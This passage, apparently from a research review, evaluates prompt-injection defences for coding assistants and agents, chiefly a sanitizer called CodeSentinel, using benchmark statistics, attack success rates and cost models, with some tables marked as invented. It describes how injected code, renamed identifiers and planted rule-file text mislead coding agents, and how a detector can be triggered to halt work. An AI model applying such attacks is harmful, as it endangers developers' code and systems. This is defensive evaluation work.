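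Unlike a typical prompt injection, this attack only needs the planted code to run, and the code doesn't have to influence the model's output. In the runs without added skills or rules, the published rates imply that the agent had not read the planted file in about 17% of successful attacks during testing and 23% during installation. A sanitizer that cleans only what the model reads could not have stopped those attacks.

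CodeSentinel's default mode leaves the repository unchanged, so even if it removed the command from the model's copy, the test program would still run the original file. The model might then be less likely to warn the user, because it would no longer see the suspicious code.

### Which comparisons does a test need?

For the commercial models, Cheng and colleagues compare CodeSentinel only with no defence. That comparison shows that attack success fell after cleaning, but it does not show whether finding the triggers was the reason. The following invented results show what other comparisons could add:

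| Treatment of the attacked code | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 27% |
| Remove as many nodes at random as the sanitizer removes | 18% |
| Remove all comments | 12% |
| Use the sanitizer | 8% |
| Remove exactly what the attacker planted | 5% |

In this example, the sanitizer reduces attack success by 19 points, but removing random nodes reduces it by nine. The random nodes should match the nodes the sanitizer removes in type and length, because deleting a long comment changes the input more than renaming a variable. The tester should also repeat the random removal several times, since a single draw might remove the trigger by chance.

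Removing all comments is a simple alternative that needs no surrogate model or thresholds. It should work well against INSEC and most ShadowCode attacks but do nothing against XOXO or ITGen, which rename identifiers. In the GitHub census, stripping hidden HTML comments ended compliance with every replayed attack. If a sanitizer protects no better than this, its main possible advantage is keeping useful comments.

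The last row estimates what a perfect sanitizer could achieve. The remaining 5% comes from the model's ordinary errors, so the real sanitizer in this example is only three points from the best possible result.

Every comparison needs repeated runs, because an attack that fails once may succeed later. An attack that works in 10% of runs has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Zhu and colleagues ran each combination of repository, request and attack once so that they could include more combinations. Their results give a useful average, but can't distinguish attacks that always work from those that work occasionally. An attacker can also change the text between attempts, so defences still need to be tested against adaptive attacks, even if fixed attacks are repeated.

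### What developers report

Developers publish some results for repeated attempts in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* gives Anthropic's results for coding tests run without additional safeguards. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.7% of the time with one attempt and 17.5% with up to 200. If the attempts had been independent, the rate for 200 would have been about 75%, so the successes were probably concentrated in a few test scenarios. For Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate was zero in both cases.

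Safeguards cannot improve on a rate of zero, so Anthropic's results for other uses are more informative about them. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. Safeguards had a much larger effect on a later browser agent, reducing the success rate per attempt for Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

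For newer models, Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8. The older Opus 4.6 had a rate of zero, possibly because the attacks have since improved, so rates from different system cards may not be comparable.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes further gains in coding. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that attack success falls to about zero when Claude Code combines the model with injection probes and its Auto Mode. The quotation does not give each layer's contribution.

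Comparisons between developers are harder to find. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from a general benchmark of indirect injections. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, so it gives no comparable rate for coding agents.

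A near-zero rate in a system card also may not apply to every kind of attack. When Wang and colleagues planted text in rule files, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 imported the attacker's package in 31% to 59% of tasks, depending on the package. The coding results above are for different models, which may explain part of the gap. The location of the text probably matters too, because an agent normally loads a rule file to follow it.

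## Does cleaning the code leave benign code generation as good as before?

Most requests to a coding assistant contain no attack, so a sanitizer works mainly on harmless code. Cheng and colleagues tested CodeSentinel on benign samples from three public benchmarks and concluded that it "mostly preserves" their usefulness. The loss ranged from zero to almost a third, depending on the measure.

### Four measures that can disagree

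**Compile rate** is the share of programs that a compiler accepts. This is a weak check in Python, because the compiler catches syntax errors but not calls to functions that don't exist. **Pass@1** is stricter because the tester runs the program and checks its results.

The other two measures only compare texts. **Exact match** is the share of outputs identical to a reference, usually the code that the original programmer wrote. **BLEU-4**, which comes from machine translation, gives partial credit for shared sequences of tokens:

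```text
BLEU-4 = (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4) × length penalty
```

Here p1 is the share of single tokens in the output that also occur in the reference, p2 is the same share for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and so on up to sequences of four. The penalty lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference.

Suppose a project contains this function:

```python
def area(width, height):
    return width * height
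```

A sanitizer wrongly flags `width` and renames it `v1` in the copy the model reads. The model must then complete a line in another file, where the original programmer wrote `size = area(width=3, height=2)`. The table compares that line with two others the model might write. The test checks that `size` equals 6.

| Completed line | Compiles | Passes the test | Exact match | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
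| `size = area(width=3, height=2)` | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| `size = area(v1=3, height=2)` | Yes | No | No | 0.73 |
| `size = area(3, 2)` | Yes | Yes | No | 0.28 |

The second line compiles but fails when it runs, because the real function has no parameter named `v1`. The third line works but differs from the original. BLEU-4 ranks the broken line well above the working one.

### What the three benchmarks ask of a model

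In each of HumanEval's 164 problems, the model receives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, then writes the rest. In MBPP, the model writes a whole function from a brief description of a beginner-level task. Testers score the answers to both benchmarks by running the model's code.

In RepoBench, a model predicts the next line of a file in a real project, given code from the project's other files. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) describes it as a setting where models must use project-level context instead of isolated functions. Testers normally compare the predicted line with the original line without running it.

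### CodeSentinel's results on clean code

Cheng and colleagues discuss five results:

| Benchmark and measure | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, compile rate | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| MBPP, compile rate | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| MBPP, pass@1 | 96.11% | 89.88% | −6.23 |
| RepoBench, exact match | 100% | 67.33% | −32.67 |
| RepoBench, BLEU-4 | 100% | 94.05% | −5.95 |

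They explain that exact match fell because cleaning changes surface tokens, and point out that BLEU-4 remained high. But a high BLEU-4 score doesn't show that the code still works, as the `v1` example illustrates. The unchanged compile rate doesn't show this either, because every line in that example compiles. Of the five results, only MBPP's pass@1 shows whether programs still worked, and it fell.

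The paper doesn't state how many MBPP problems it used, but its percentages suggest 257, the size of the test split in MBPP's "sanitized" version (a hand-checked selection of problems, unrelated to prompt injection). The scores match 247 and 231 correct answers out of 257. The full test split has 500 problems, so scores on it would be multiples of 0.2 points, and 96.11% would be impossible.

If this inference is right, 16 fewer problems passed after cleaning. Only ten had failed beforehand, so cleaning fixed at most ten and broke between 16 and 26. Cheng and colleagues do not publish the results for each problem, which would show exactly how many broke and whether the failures came from renamed identifiers, replaced strings or deleted comments.

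### What did the scores compare?

Exact match and BLEU-4 both start at 100% on RepoBench, so they probably do not measure ordinary completion accuracy here. For that, a model would have to reproduce every line exactly as the programmer wrote it. More likely, Cheng and colleagues compared something with its own unsanitized version, which gives 100% by definition before any cleaning. They do not say what they compared, and there are at least two possibilities.

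They may have compared the code samples themselves before and after cleaning. The exact match score would then mean that CodeSentinel edited 32.67% of harmless samples. If BLEU-4 is an average over samples, the edited samples still averaged about 82%, so the edits were fairly small. This reading fits their remark about surface tokens. It would also make 32.67% the false positive rate for whole samples. That rate is useful, but it doesn't measure how well a model writes code.

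The published score may instead compare a model's completions with and without cleaning. In that case, cleaning changed about a third of the completions, but the score doesn't show whether the changes made them better or worse. If the model originally completed 40% of the lines correctly, its accuracy after cleaning could be anywhere from 7.3%, if every changed completion had been correct and became wrong, to 72.7%, if every one had been wrong and became correct.

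The MBPP result is also ambiguous, because Cheng and colleagues do not name the model that wrote the solutions. They might have cleaned and run MBPP's own reference solutions instead. That would fit the perfect compile rates, but reference solutions should pass their own tests, so a score of 96.11% before cleaning would be odd. If they did use the reference solutions, the drop of 6.23 points would measure how often cleaning breaks a working program. It would not measure how often a model writes worse code after reading the cleaned version, which is what a developer needs to know when using the default mode, where only the model's copy is cleaned.

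### Is there any outside code to clean?

HumanEval and MBPP are also limited as tests of a sanitizer because their problems supply only the user's request, which is the trusted prompt P. They include no outside context C, such as retrieved files, issue discussions or project documentation. A sanitizer that edits only C would have nothing to edit, so any change in the score means that the testers treated part of the problem or its solution as outside code.

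Renaming may explain some of the lost MBPP problems. Testers often include MBPP's tests in the prompt to show what the function should be called. If a sanitizer renamed the function in the prompt, the model could write a correct solution under the new name and fail the original tests. A sanitizer in real use would not cause this problem if it left the user's request unchanged.

RepoBench includes the outside code needed to test whether cleaning harms code generation. *CARET* (2026), a study of completion across a whole repository, reports that correct answers often depend on identifiers, function signatures and usage patterns from other files, all of which a sanitizer may rename or remove. But RepoBench compares text and runs no tests, so it cannot show whether a changed line still works. The other two benchmarks run tests but include no outside code.

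RepoExec and DevEval require a model to write code for existing repositories. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) reports pass@1 on both. GPT-OSS-120B scored 46.48% on RepoExec and 41.67% on DevEval when a retrieval system supplied relevant code. Removing all information about external libraries lowered pass@1 by between 0.2 and about 3 points, depending on the model and benchmark. Since removing an entire category of context can lower the score so little, a sanitizer that edits a few nodes might have an effect too small for a short test to detect.

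### What models lose without comments

Studies that removed or added comments and measured the effect on a model have produced widely differing results, some of which *Inside Out* (2025) summarizes. On RepoQA, a test of understanding long code, most models improved when all comments were removed, though Gemini models did not. In a study that asked models to write unit tests, missing comments mattered little, but incorrect comments did substantial harm. A sanitizer that deleted every comment might therefore not reduce performance on some tasks.

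Bug fixing gives the opposite result. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) tested models on buggy code with and without comments. One model trained on commented code had an exact match rate of 9.80% with comments and 2.78% without. A version of DeepSeek-Coder that was also trained on commented code scored 12.77% with comments and 5.09% without.

The first model's score on CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU that also compares code structure, was 80.38% with comments and 78.18% without. Removing the comments eliminated about 72% of the exact repairs but lowered the similarity score by only 2.2 points. A buggy program and its correction are usually almost identical, so a model can miss the fix and still score well on similarity. BLEU-4 is a different measure, but this result is a good reason not to rely on CodeSentinel's 94.05% as evidence that little was lost.

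Comments can also make performance worse. In *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation* (2026), three models wrote comments for code that other models then translated into another programming language. Adding these comments changed translation accuracy by between −90% and +435%, depending on the models and languages.

This variation arises partly because comments differ in the information they give the model. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models blocks of comments that stronger models had written while solving programming problems. Comments from solutions that passed the tests raised the weaker models' pass@1 by 17.2% on average. Comments from failed solutions gave no reliable gain, and comments written for a different problem lowered pass@1 by 20.8%. The number of comments in a model's own solution did not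 reliably predict whether it would pass.

These comments were in the model's partly written answer, not in outside code, but the finding affects how to interpret the removal studies. A study that strips every comment measures their average value. CodeSentinel's third layer flags comments for their influence, so those it flags wrongly are more likely than average to contain something the model needed. The loss per deleted comment could therefore be much larger than these studies suggest.

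Coding agents may depend less on comments because they can read more of the source. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether short descriptions of the code help agents resolve real issues. Across two model families and ten repositories, the descriptions did not improve results when the agent also had the source, and longer documentation sometimes made results slightly worse. The study tested adding new descriptions, so it doesn't establish that removing a project's own comments is harmless.

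*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compares agents on cleaner and messier versions of the same repositories. Some pairs also differed a lot in their comments, so the study removed redundant comments and restored missing documentation until the two versions matched. It concludes that comments did not cause the difference in how many tokens the agents used. A study of correctness, rather than token use, could reach a different result.

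### What models lose when names change

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) renamed identifiers in four ways without changing what the programs do, then gave models a program with a test and asked them to predict its output. They used 37 complex programs from ClassEval, a set of Python classes, and 96 solutions from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and ran each sample five times. The table gives the average change in pass@1, calculated from their results for GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Here pass@1 is the share of outputs a model predicts correctly in one attempt.

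| New names | ClassEval, change in points | LiveCodeBench, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral placeholders such as `var1` | −3.7 | −7.0 |
| Strings of characters that look alike | −9.3 | −14.1 |
| Terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine | −1.8 | −9.4 |
| Names that suggest the wrong behaviour | −4.0 | −3.2 |

The choice of replacement matters. Strings of similar-looking characters did at least twice as much damage as neutral placeholders. Cheng and colleagues say only that CodeSentinel uses "fresh scope-consistent names", which could mean either kind. The misleading names did no more harm on average than the placeholders, and on LiveCodeBench they did less. Replacing a misleading name with a placeholder might therefore not restore a model's accuracy. (Le and colleagues did not search for the names that would do the most harm, as the XOXO attack does.)

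Names mattered more when a model had to explain what a class was for. GPT-4o's score for summarizing ClassEval classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 after renaming, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o identified a Minesweeper game from names such as `MinesweeperGame` in the original code. After renaming, it described the code line by line and did not mention the game. Summaries of LiveCodeBench programs changed much less, possibly because those programs already used short, uninformative names.

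Some of the lost accuracy may have come from memorization. When Le and colleagues changed the inputs to LiveCodeBench programs, Llama 4 Maverick still gave the old dataset's answer nine times with the original names, five times with similar-looking strings as names, and three times with misleading names. The original names had apparently helped it recall answers it had seen in training. Losing that help lowers a benchmark score, but it might not affect a developer whose private code the model has never seen.

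*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigated this problem with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from public Python projects. For each model checked, human reviewers found clear evidence of memorization in more than 65% of the issues. In more than 18%, the model could recall parts of the actual fix or its tests.

They then renamed files, functions, classes and other project-specific items. A translation program replaced parts of names consistently, so `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` throughout the project, but it left the names of outside libraries alone. It also translated the agent's commands back to the original names before running them. The real program therefore never changed, and the agent's final edit fitted the original files.

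| Model | Pass@1 with original names | Pass@1 with new names | Increase in actions | Increase in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 63.3% | 162.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 32.6% | 108.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 112.4% | 218.3% |

All three models solved fewer issues with the new names, even though the names were consistent and plausible. Rewriting the issue descriptions had much less effect. Two models' scores stayed the same, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's fell by 2 points.

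To find out whether the new names made the work harder or just removed familiar cues, Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues that were newer than the model. They applied all their changes, including rewritten descriptions and reordered code. The model solved 17.27% of the issues both with and without the changes, so they conclude that the earlier drop came from the loss of familiar cues. The evidence is limited because 17.27% is only 19 issues. On the older benchmark, the same set of changes had eliminated about 24% of the model's successes. Here that would be four or five issues, a loss small enough for chance to hide. The changes also increased the agent's input tokens on the new issues by 22%.

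These experiments rename far more than a sanitizer normally would. They show that names can affect correctness and cost, but predicting CodeSentinel's effect from them would require knowing how many names it changes in ordinary projects.

### A more direct test

A tester could measure benign utility by giving a model the same repository tasks with original and sanitized context, then running the project's tests on the code it writes. SWE-bench's scoring method is suitable for this. *UTBoost* (2025) explains that SWE-bench checks whether a proposed correction fixes the issue by running tests that failed before it, and whether it breaks anything else by running tests that already passed.

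The sanitizer should process everything that would come from outside in real use, including retrieved files, issue discussions and command output, but leave the user's request unchanged. At least some tasks should be newer than the model's training data or come from private projects. Otherwise, a sanitizer that changes names from the training data could appear to do more harm than it would in a developer's own code.

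The tester should also report separate results for tasks where the sanitizer edited something and tasks where it did not. The following results are invented:

| Tasks | Number | Solved with original context | Solved with sanitized context | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing edited | 300 | 150 (50%) | 152 (50.7%) | +0.7 |
| Something edited | 100 | 50 (50%) | 38 (38%) | −12 |
| All tasks | 400 | 200 (50%) | 190 (47.5%) | −2.5 |

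The overall loss of 2.5 points looks small only because the sanitizer left most tasks unedited. If it edited 80% of another team's tasks, that team could expect to lose nearly ten points. In the unedited tasks, the model receives the same input with and without the sanitizer, so any difference in results comes from random variation between runs. The tester can use that difference to judge how much of the change in the edited tasks might also be random.

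A coding agent may open different files in each run, and an early edit can change what it reads later, so the tester has to decide in advance how to sort the tasks. One solution is to record which files the agent opens with the original context, run the sanitizer on those files, and sort the tasks by whether the sanitizer changes any of the files.

Separate results for comments, strings and identifiers would show developers what to fix. The tester could also run the project's existing tests on the sanitized copy before the model does any work. Chen and colleagues used a similar check when they reordered and rewrote code, keeping a new version only if the tests that had passed still passed and the bug was still there. A sanitizer test should include the broken copies in its results, because users would receive them too. It should count them separately, to distinguish edits that break the program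 from edits that leave it working but confuse the model.

Changing names in the code can make an agent work longer without lowering the share of tasks it solves. In one Django issue that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent produced the same correction either way, but it needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the changed ones. The pass@1 score would be the same, but the developer would wait longer and pay for more tokens. Testers should therefore report actions and tokens as well.

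Sanitizer evaluations also need to show that their test can detect a difference. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* included a positive control, a condition known to improve the agent's results, and confirmed that the evaluation detected the improvement. A sanitizer test could compare the normal context with one that also names the file containing the bug. If even that help made no measurable difference, equal scores with and without cleaning would be weak evidence that cleaning does no harm.

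Even a large number of runs may not give a clear answer. *RepoGuardBench* compared eight lightweight defences for coding agents in 2,340 runs with four sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model, and found no statistically clear winner on utility among the five main defences. To measure how cleaning affects benign code generation, testers need enough tasks in which the sanitizer edits something. If it rarely edits benign code, they may have to screen thousands of tasks to find them.

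## How can protection and lost quality be compared fairly?

A statistical test can find no significant loss in quality after the context is sanitized, even when the true loss is large. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks with the original context and 47 with the sanitized one, failing ten it had solved and solving seven it had failed. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.63), but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 5 percentage points to a loss of 11, so the result is not evidence that the sanitizer is harmless.

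### Fixing the acceptable loss first

Medical researchers handle this problem with non-inferiority tests, which treat a loss as unacceptable until the data rule that out. For a sanitizer, the test would work like this:

```text
L = share of tasks solved with original context − share solved with sanitized context
m = the largest acceptable loss, fixed before the test

accept the sanitizer if the upper 95% confidence limit on L is below m
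```

According to *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), this kind of test is useful when a new model has an advantage that the performance score does not capture. A sanitizer fits that description because a score on harmless code does not measure how well it stops attacks.

Testers can't set the margin m from statistics alone. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) bases it partly on clinical judgment. For code-generating systems, the equivalent is a judgment about how many failed tasks developers would accept in return for protection. Testers also have to choose the margin before they see the results. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call tools, applies a 7-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known, and properly labels that analysis exploratory. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids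 the choice by reporting the tightest margin its data support, so readers can apply their own standard.

A statistically significant difference can also be small enough to accept. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages. The gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin, so the scores still counted as equivalent. With a 3-point margin, the largest gap would have been too big to count as equivalent.

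### No losses in 164 problems

CodeSentinel left the compile rate on HumanEval at 100%. If Cheng and colleagues used all 164 problems, all 164 programs still compiled. At a rate of 100%, the usual standard error for a proportion p, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such formulas can greatly understate uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

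An exact calculation gives a more sensible answer. If cleaning breaks a share q of programs, the chance of seeing no losses in 164 is (1 − q)^164. The upper limit is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

```text
(1 − q)^164 = 0.05
q = 1 − 0.05^(1/164) ≈ 1.8%
```

Even if a sanitizer causes no losses on HumanEval, its true loss could therefore be as high as about 1.8%. A tester who tolerates a loss of at most 1 point could never accept a sanitizer on this evidence, and would need at least 299 problems with no losses.

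### A net loss of 16 problems

On MBPP, the published percentages suggest that 16 fewer of 257 problems passed after cleaning. The same problems appear in both conditions, so the right test is a paired one. McNemar's test ignores every problem with the same result both times and asks whether the remaining losses and gains are as balanced as coin tosses would be. It needs both counts, which Cheng and colleagues do not publish, but their pass rates put the true split between these two:

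| | Fewest possible changes | Most possible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Problems lost | 16 | 26 |
| Problems gained | 0 | 10 |
| Net loss | 6.2 points | 6.2 points |
| McNemar's test, exact p | 0.00003 | 0.011 |
| Approximate 95% interval for the net loss | 3.3 to 9.2 points | 1.7 to 10.7 points |
| Tightest margin the data support | 8.7 points | 10.0 points |

The first p-value is the chance that 16 coin tosses all land the same way, 2 × 0.5^16. The second is the chance that 36 tosses split at least as unevenly as 26 to 10. Under both splits, the loss is significant and CodeSentinel would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points. With a margin of 2 points, the first split would show that the loss exceeds the margin, while the second would be inconclusive. The second split is less plausible, because cleaning would have to fix every problem that failed before.

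Losses and gains on individual tasks often cancel almost completely. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) studied 1,707 comparisons between language models and smaller, compressed versions of them. In 145 comparisons, both versions had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. A sanitizer could likewise break as many tasks as it fixes and appear to have no effect, even though developers would notice the tasks it broke.

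Singh also gives a formula for the number of problems a test needs. If d is the share of problems whose result changes in either direction:

```text
n = ( 2.486 × √d / m )²
```

With a margin of 2 points, a non-inferiority test needs about 960 problems under the first MBPP split, and about 2,170 under the second, to give a harmless sanitizer an 80% chance of passing. Singh presents the formula for equivalence tests, which must also rule out a large gain, so the same numbers of problems give only about a 60% chance of passing those. A sanitizer that does some harm, but less than the margin allows, would need a larger test.

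Saving each item's result and linking it across conditions takes little extra work. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept each item's result but did not link the items across conditions, so it could not run McNemar's test on 5,000 of them. None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh audited stated a margin in advance or came with item-by-item results for the relevant tasks.

### Error bars that reflect the test

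Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the number of questions and a standard error with every score, and comparing two models question by question when they answer the same ones. The standard error needs a further correction when questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. Tasks from one repository form a similar group, because a sanitizer that damages a widely used name can spoil several at once.

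Repeated runs reduce the variance of a score only up to a point. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third and answering four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against making a model's answers less random just to shrink the error bars, because this changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variance.

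Practice still lags behind this advice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. It also describes how to measure chance variation by comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate grouped errors and correct for multiple comparisons, which matters if a tester tries ten thresholds and reports the best.

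### One threshold, two kinds of error

Lowering a sanitizer's threshold makes it catch more triggers but also damage more harmless code. The table gives invented results for sanitizer A at three thresholds, sanitizer B at its default setting, and a rule that deletes every comment.

| Setting | Triggers missed | Clean files edited | Attack success | Ordinary tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sanitizer | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
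| A, cautious | 40% | 2% | 12% | 0.5% |
| A, middle | 20% | 8% | 6% | 2% |
| A, aggressive | 10% | 24% | 3% | 6% |
| B, default | 15% | 24% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Delete all comments | 50% | 90% | 15% | 3% |

As the threshold falls, each additional attack stopped means more ordinary tasks lost. Moving A from cautious to middle stops six more attacks per 100 and loses 1.5 more ordinary tasks per 100. The next step stops only three more attacks and loses four more tasks.

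If A's default is the middle setting, B looks safer when both run at their defaults, because 4.5% of attacks succeed against B and 6% against A. But B loses 6% of ordinary tasks, three times as many as A. When A runs at the threshold where it also loses 6% of tasks, only 3% of attacks succeed, so A is better at that level of task loss.

Testers can instead match defences on their false positive rates, which are easier to measure because they don't require running the tasks. This is less reliable when defences make different kinds of edits. Deleting all comments changes nearly four times as many clean files as A's aggressive setting but loses half as many tasks, so matching on lost tasks is fairer here. At a loss of 3%, A would let between 3% and 6% of attacks succeed, compared with 15% for the simple rule.

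Cheng and colleagues report attack success and benign utility for CodeSentinel at only one setting, so readers can't plot the trade-off between the two or compare CodeSentinel with another defence at an equal loss of utility.

### Tasks that need outside instructions

**Utility under attack** is the share of attacked runs in which the system still completes the user's task, which benign utility does not measure. A defence can score well on benign utility but badly on utility under attack if it responds to an injection by discarding all the surrounding content. Utility under attack is also separate from attack success, because an agent may complete both the user's task and the attacker's, or neither.

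In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report all three measures for ten defences. They argue that older benchmarks reward defences for ignoring outside text. On AgentDojo, for example, an agent can plan 91 of the 97 tasks from the user's request alone, so a defence can block every later instruction and lose little.

AgentDyn has 60 tasks, 20 each in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each requires the agent to change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. For example, when an agent tries to push code, GitHub may report a conflict, with an instruction to pull the latest version first. Li and colleagues combined the tasks with 28 injections to make 560 attack cases. They put the injections only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in a web page's advertising space.

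These are the results for nine of the defences with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Sandwich | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard, version 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
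| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PromptGuard shows why utility should be measured both with and without an attack. It did not visibly reduce utility without an attack, but under attack the agent completed only about a fifth of its tasks. When PromptGuard detects an injection, it discards the whole tool output, including information the agent needs. An attacker could therefore stop the agent's work by planting text just to trigger the detector.

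CaMeL has an attack success rate of zero, but the agent never completed a task because CaMeL writes a fixed program from the user's request and can't adapt when the task changes. PIGuard and ProtectAI failed because they could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Li and two colleagues also developed PIGuard and DRIFT, so PIGuard's failure shows that the benchmark does not simply favour their own work.

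The tenth defence, Meta SecAlign, is a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B. It had 55.0% benign utility, 53.4% utility under attack and 9.0% attack success. Li and colleagues consider it the most practical of the ten. But the original Llama model completed only 10.0% of the benign tasks and had 11.9% attack success, so the training improved the model's general ability to use tools and only slightly improved its resistance to attacks.

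Small differences in these figures mean little. Each benign score comes from 60 tasks, so the sandwich defence's ten-point gain over no defence is only six tasks. The 560 attacked cases reuse the same tasks and injections, so they are less independent than an ordinary standard error assumes. The drops for PIGuard and CaMeL are far too large to be due to chance.

The balance between protection and lost quality shifts further with newer models, because fewer attacks succeed against them. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the benign tasks, and the standard attack succeeded in only 0.9% of cases. PIGuard reduced the model's benign utility to 13.3%. It could therefore prevent at most one successful attack per 100 attacked runs, while the model completed about 58 fewer benign tasks per 100. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models. An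 adaptive version raised the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.0%, but PIGuard's protection would still be very small relative to the lost utility.

AgentDyn probably overstates the losses in everyday use, since every one of its tasks depends on an outside instruction. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, although asking the user would sometimes be safest. Still, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that many defences score well by suppressing context and then fail on tasks that need it. *ActGuard* (2026), a later defence that checks an agent's actions before they run, uses AgentDyn for this reason.

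None of the ten defences is a sanitizer for code, and the GitHub tasks involve managing repositories more than writing programs. CodeSentinel could face the same difficulty, because its third layer flags influential text whether or not that text is helpful.

### Running time

Cheng and colleagues show CodeSentinel's running time per code sample only in a chart, and they call it low without giving a number. The surrogate model takes up most of that time. It processes the full input once to score its tokens and once more for each node that layer 3 neutralizes. If layer 3 neutralizes ten nodes, the model makes 11 full passes, plus shorter ones for the text of individual nodes.

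According to the paper, the method stays practical because flagged nodes exit early. Early exit can't save much on harmless code, where the early layers should flag almost nothing. The limit on how many nodes layer 3 may check probably matters more, but the paper does not state that limit.

Time per sample also understates the delay for a coding agent that opens many files. At two seconds each, 40 files would add 80 seconds. CodeSentinel can't simply reuse stored scores, because layers 2 and 3 score each node together with the user's prompt and the surrounding code. A useful report would give typical and slowest times for files of several lengths, and the hardware used.

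### Putting the costs together

A team can combine these measurements into an expected cost per request:

```text
cost = π × a × H  +  (1 − π) × b × V  +  t × w
```

Here π is the share of requests that contain an attack, a is the attack success rate that remains with the defence, and H is the harm from one successful attack. b is the share of ordinary tasks lost, and V is the harm from losing one. t is the number of seconds the defence adds, and w is the harm from each second of waiting.

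This example compares two invented deployments of sanitizer A. In both, a successful attack costs $20,000 and a lost task costs $2. The sanitizer takes two seconds, at one cent per second, while deleting comments takes almost no time. The first deployment is a completion tool for a private project, where one request in 100,000 contains an attack. The second is an agent that reads public issues for a heavily targeted project, where one request in 1,000 contains an attack.

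| Setting | Private project, cost per request | Public issues, cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| No sanitizer | $0.060 | $6.00 |
| A, cautious | **$0.054** | $2.43 |
| A, middle | $0.072 | $1.26 |
| A, aggressive | $0.146 | **$0.74** |
| Delete all comments | $0.090 | $3.06 |

Of A's three thresholds, the cautious one gives the lowest overall loss for the private project and the highest for the public one. The two projects differ only in how often they are attacked. For the private project, the aggressive threshold gives more than twice the loss of having no sanitizer.

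The choice depends on π × H, the expected harm per request if every attack succeeded. With these numbers, the cautious setting is cheapest when this product is between $0.17 and $0.50, the middle setting up to $2.67, and the aggressive setting above that. The public project's product is $20, so the aggressive setting would remain cheapest even if that estimate were wrong by a factor of three. The private project's product is $0.20, which makes the cautious setting cheapest, but the middle setting would be cheapest if the true value were three times higher, and using no sanitizer would be cheapest if it were three times lower.

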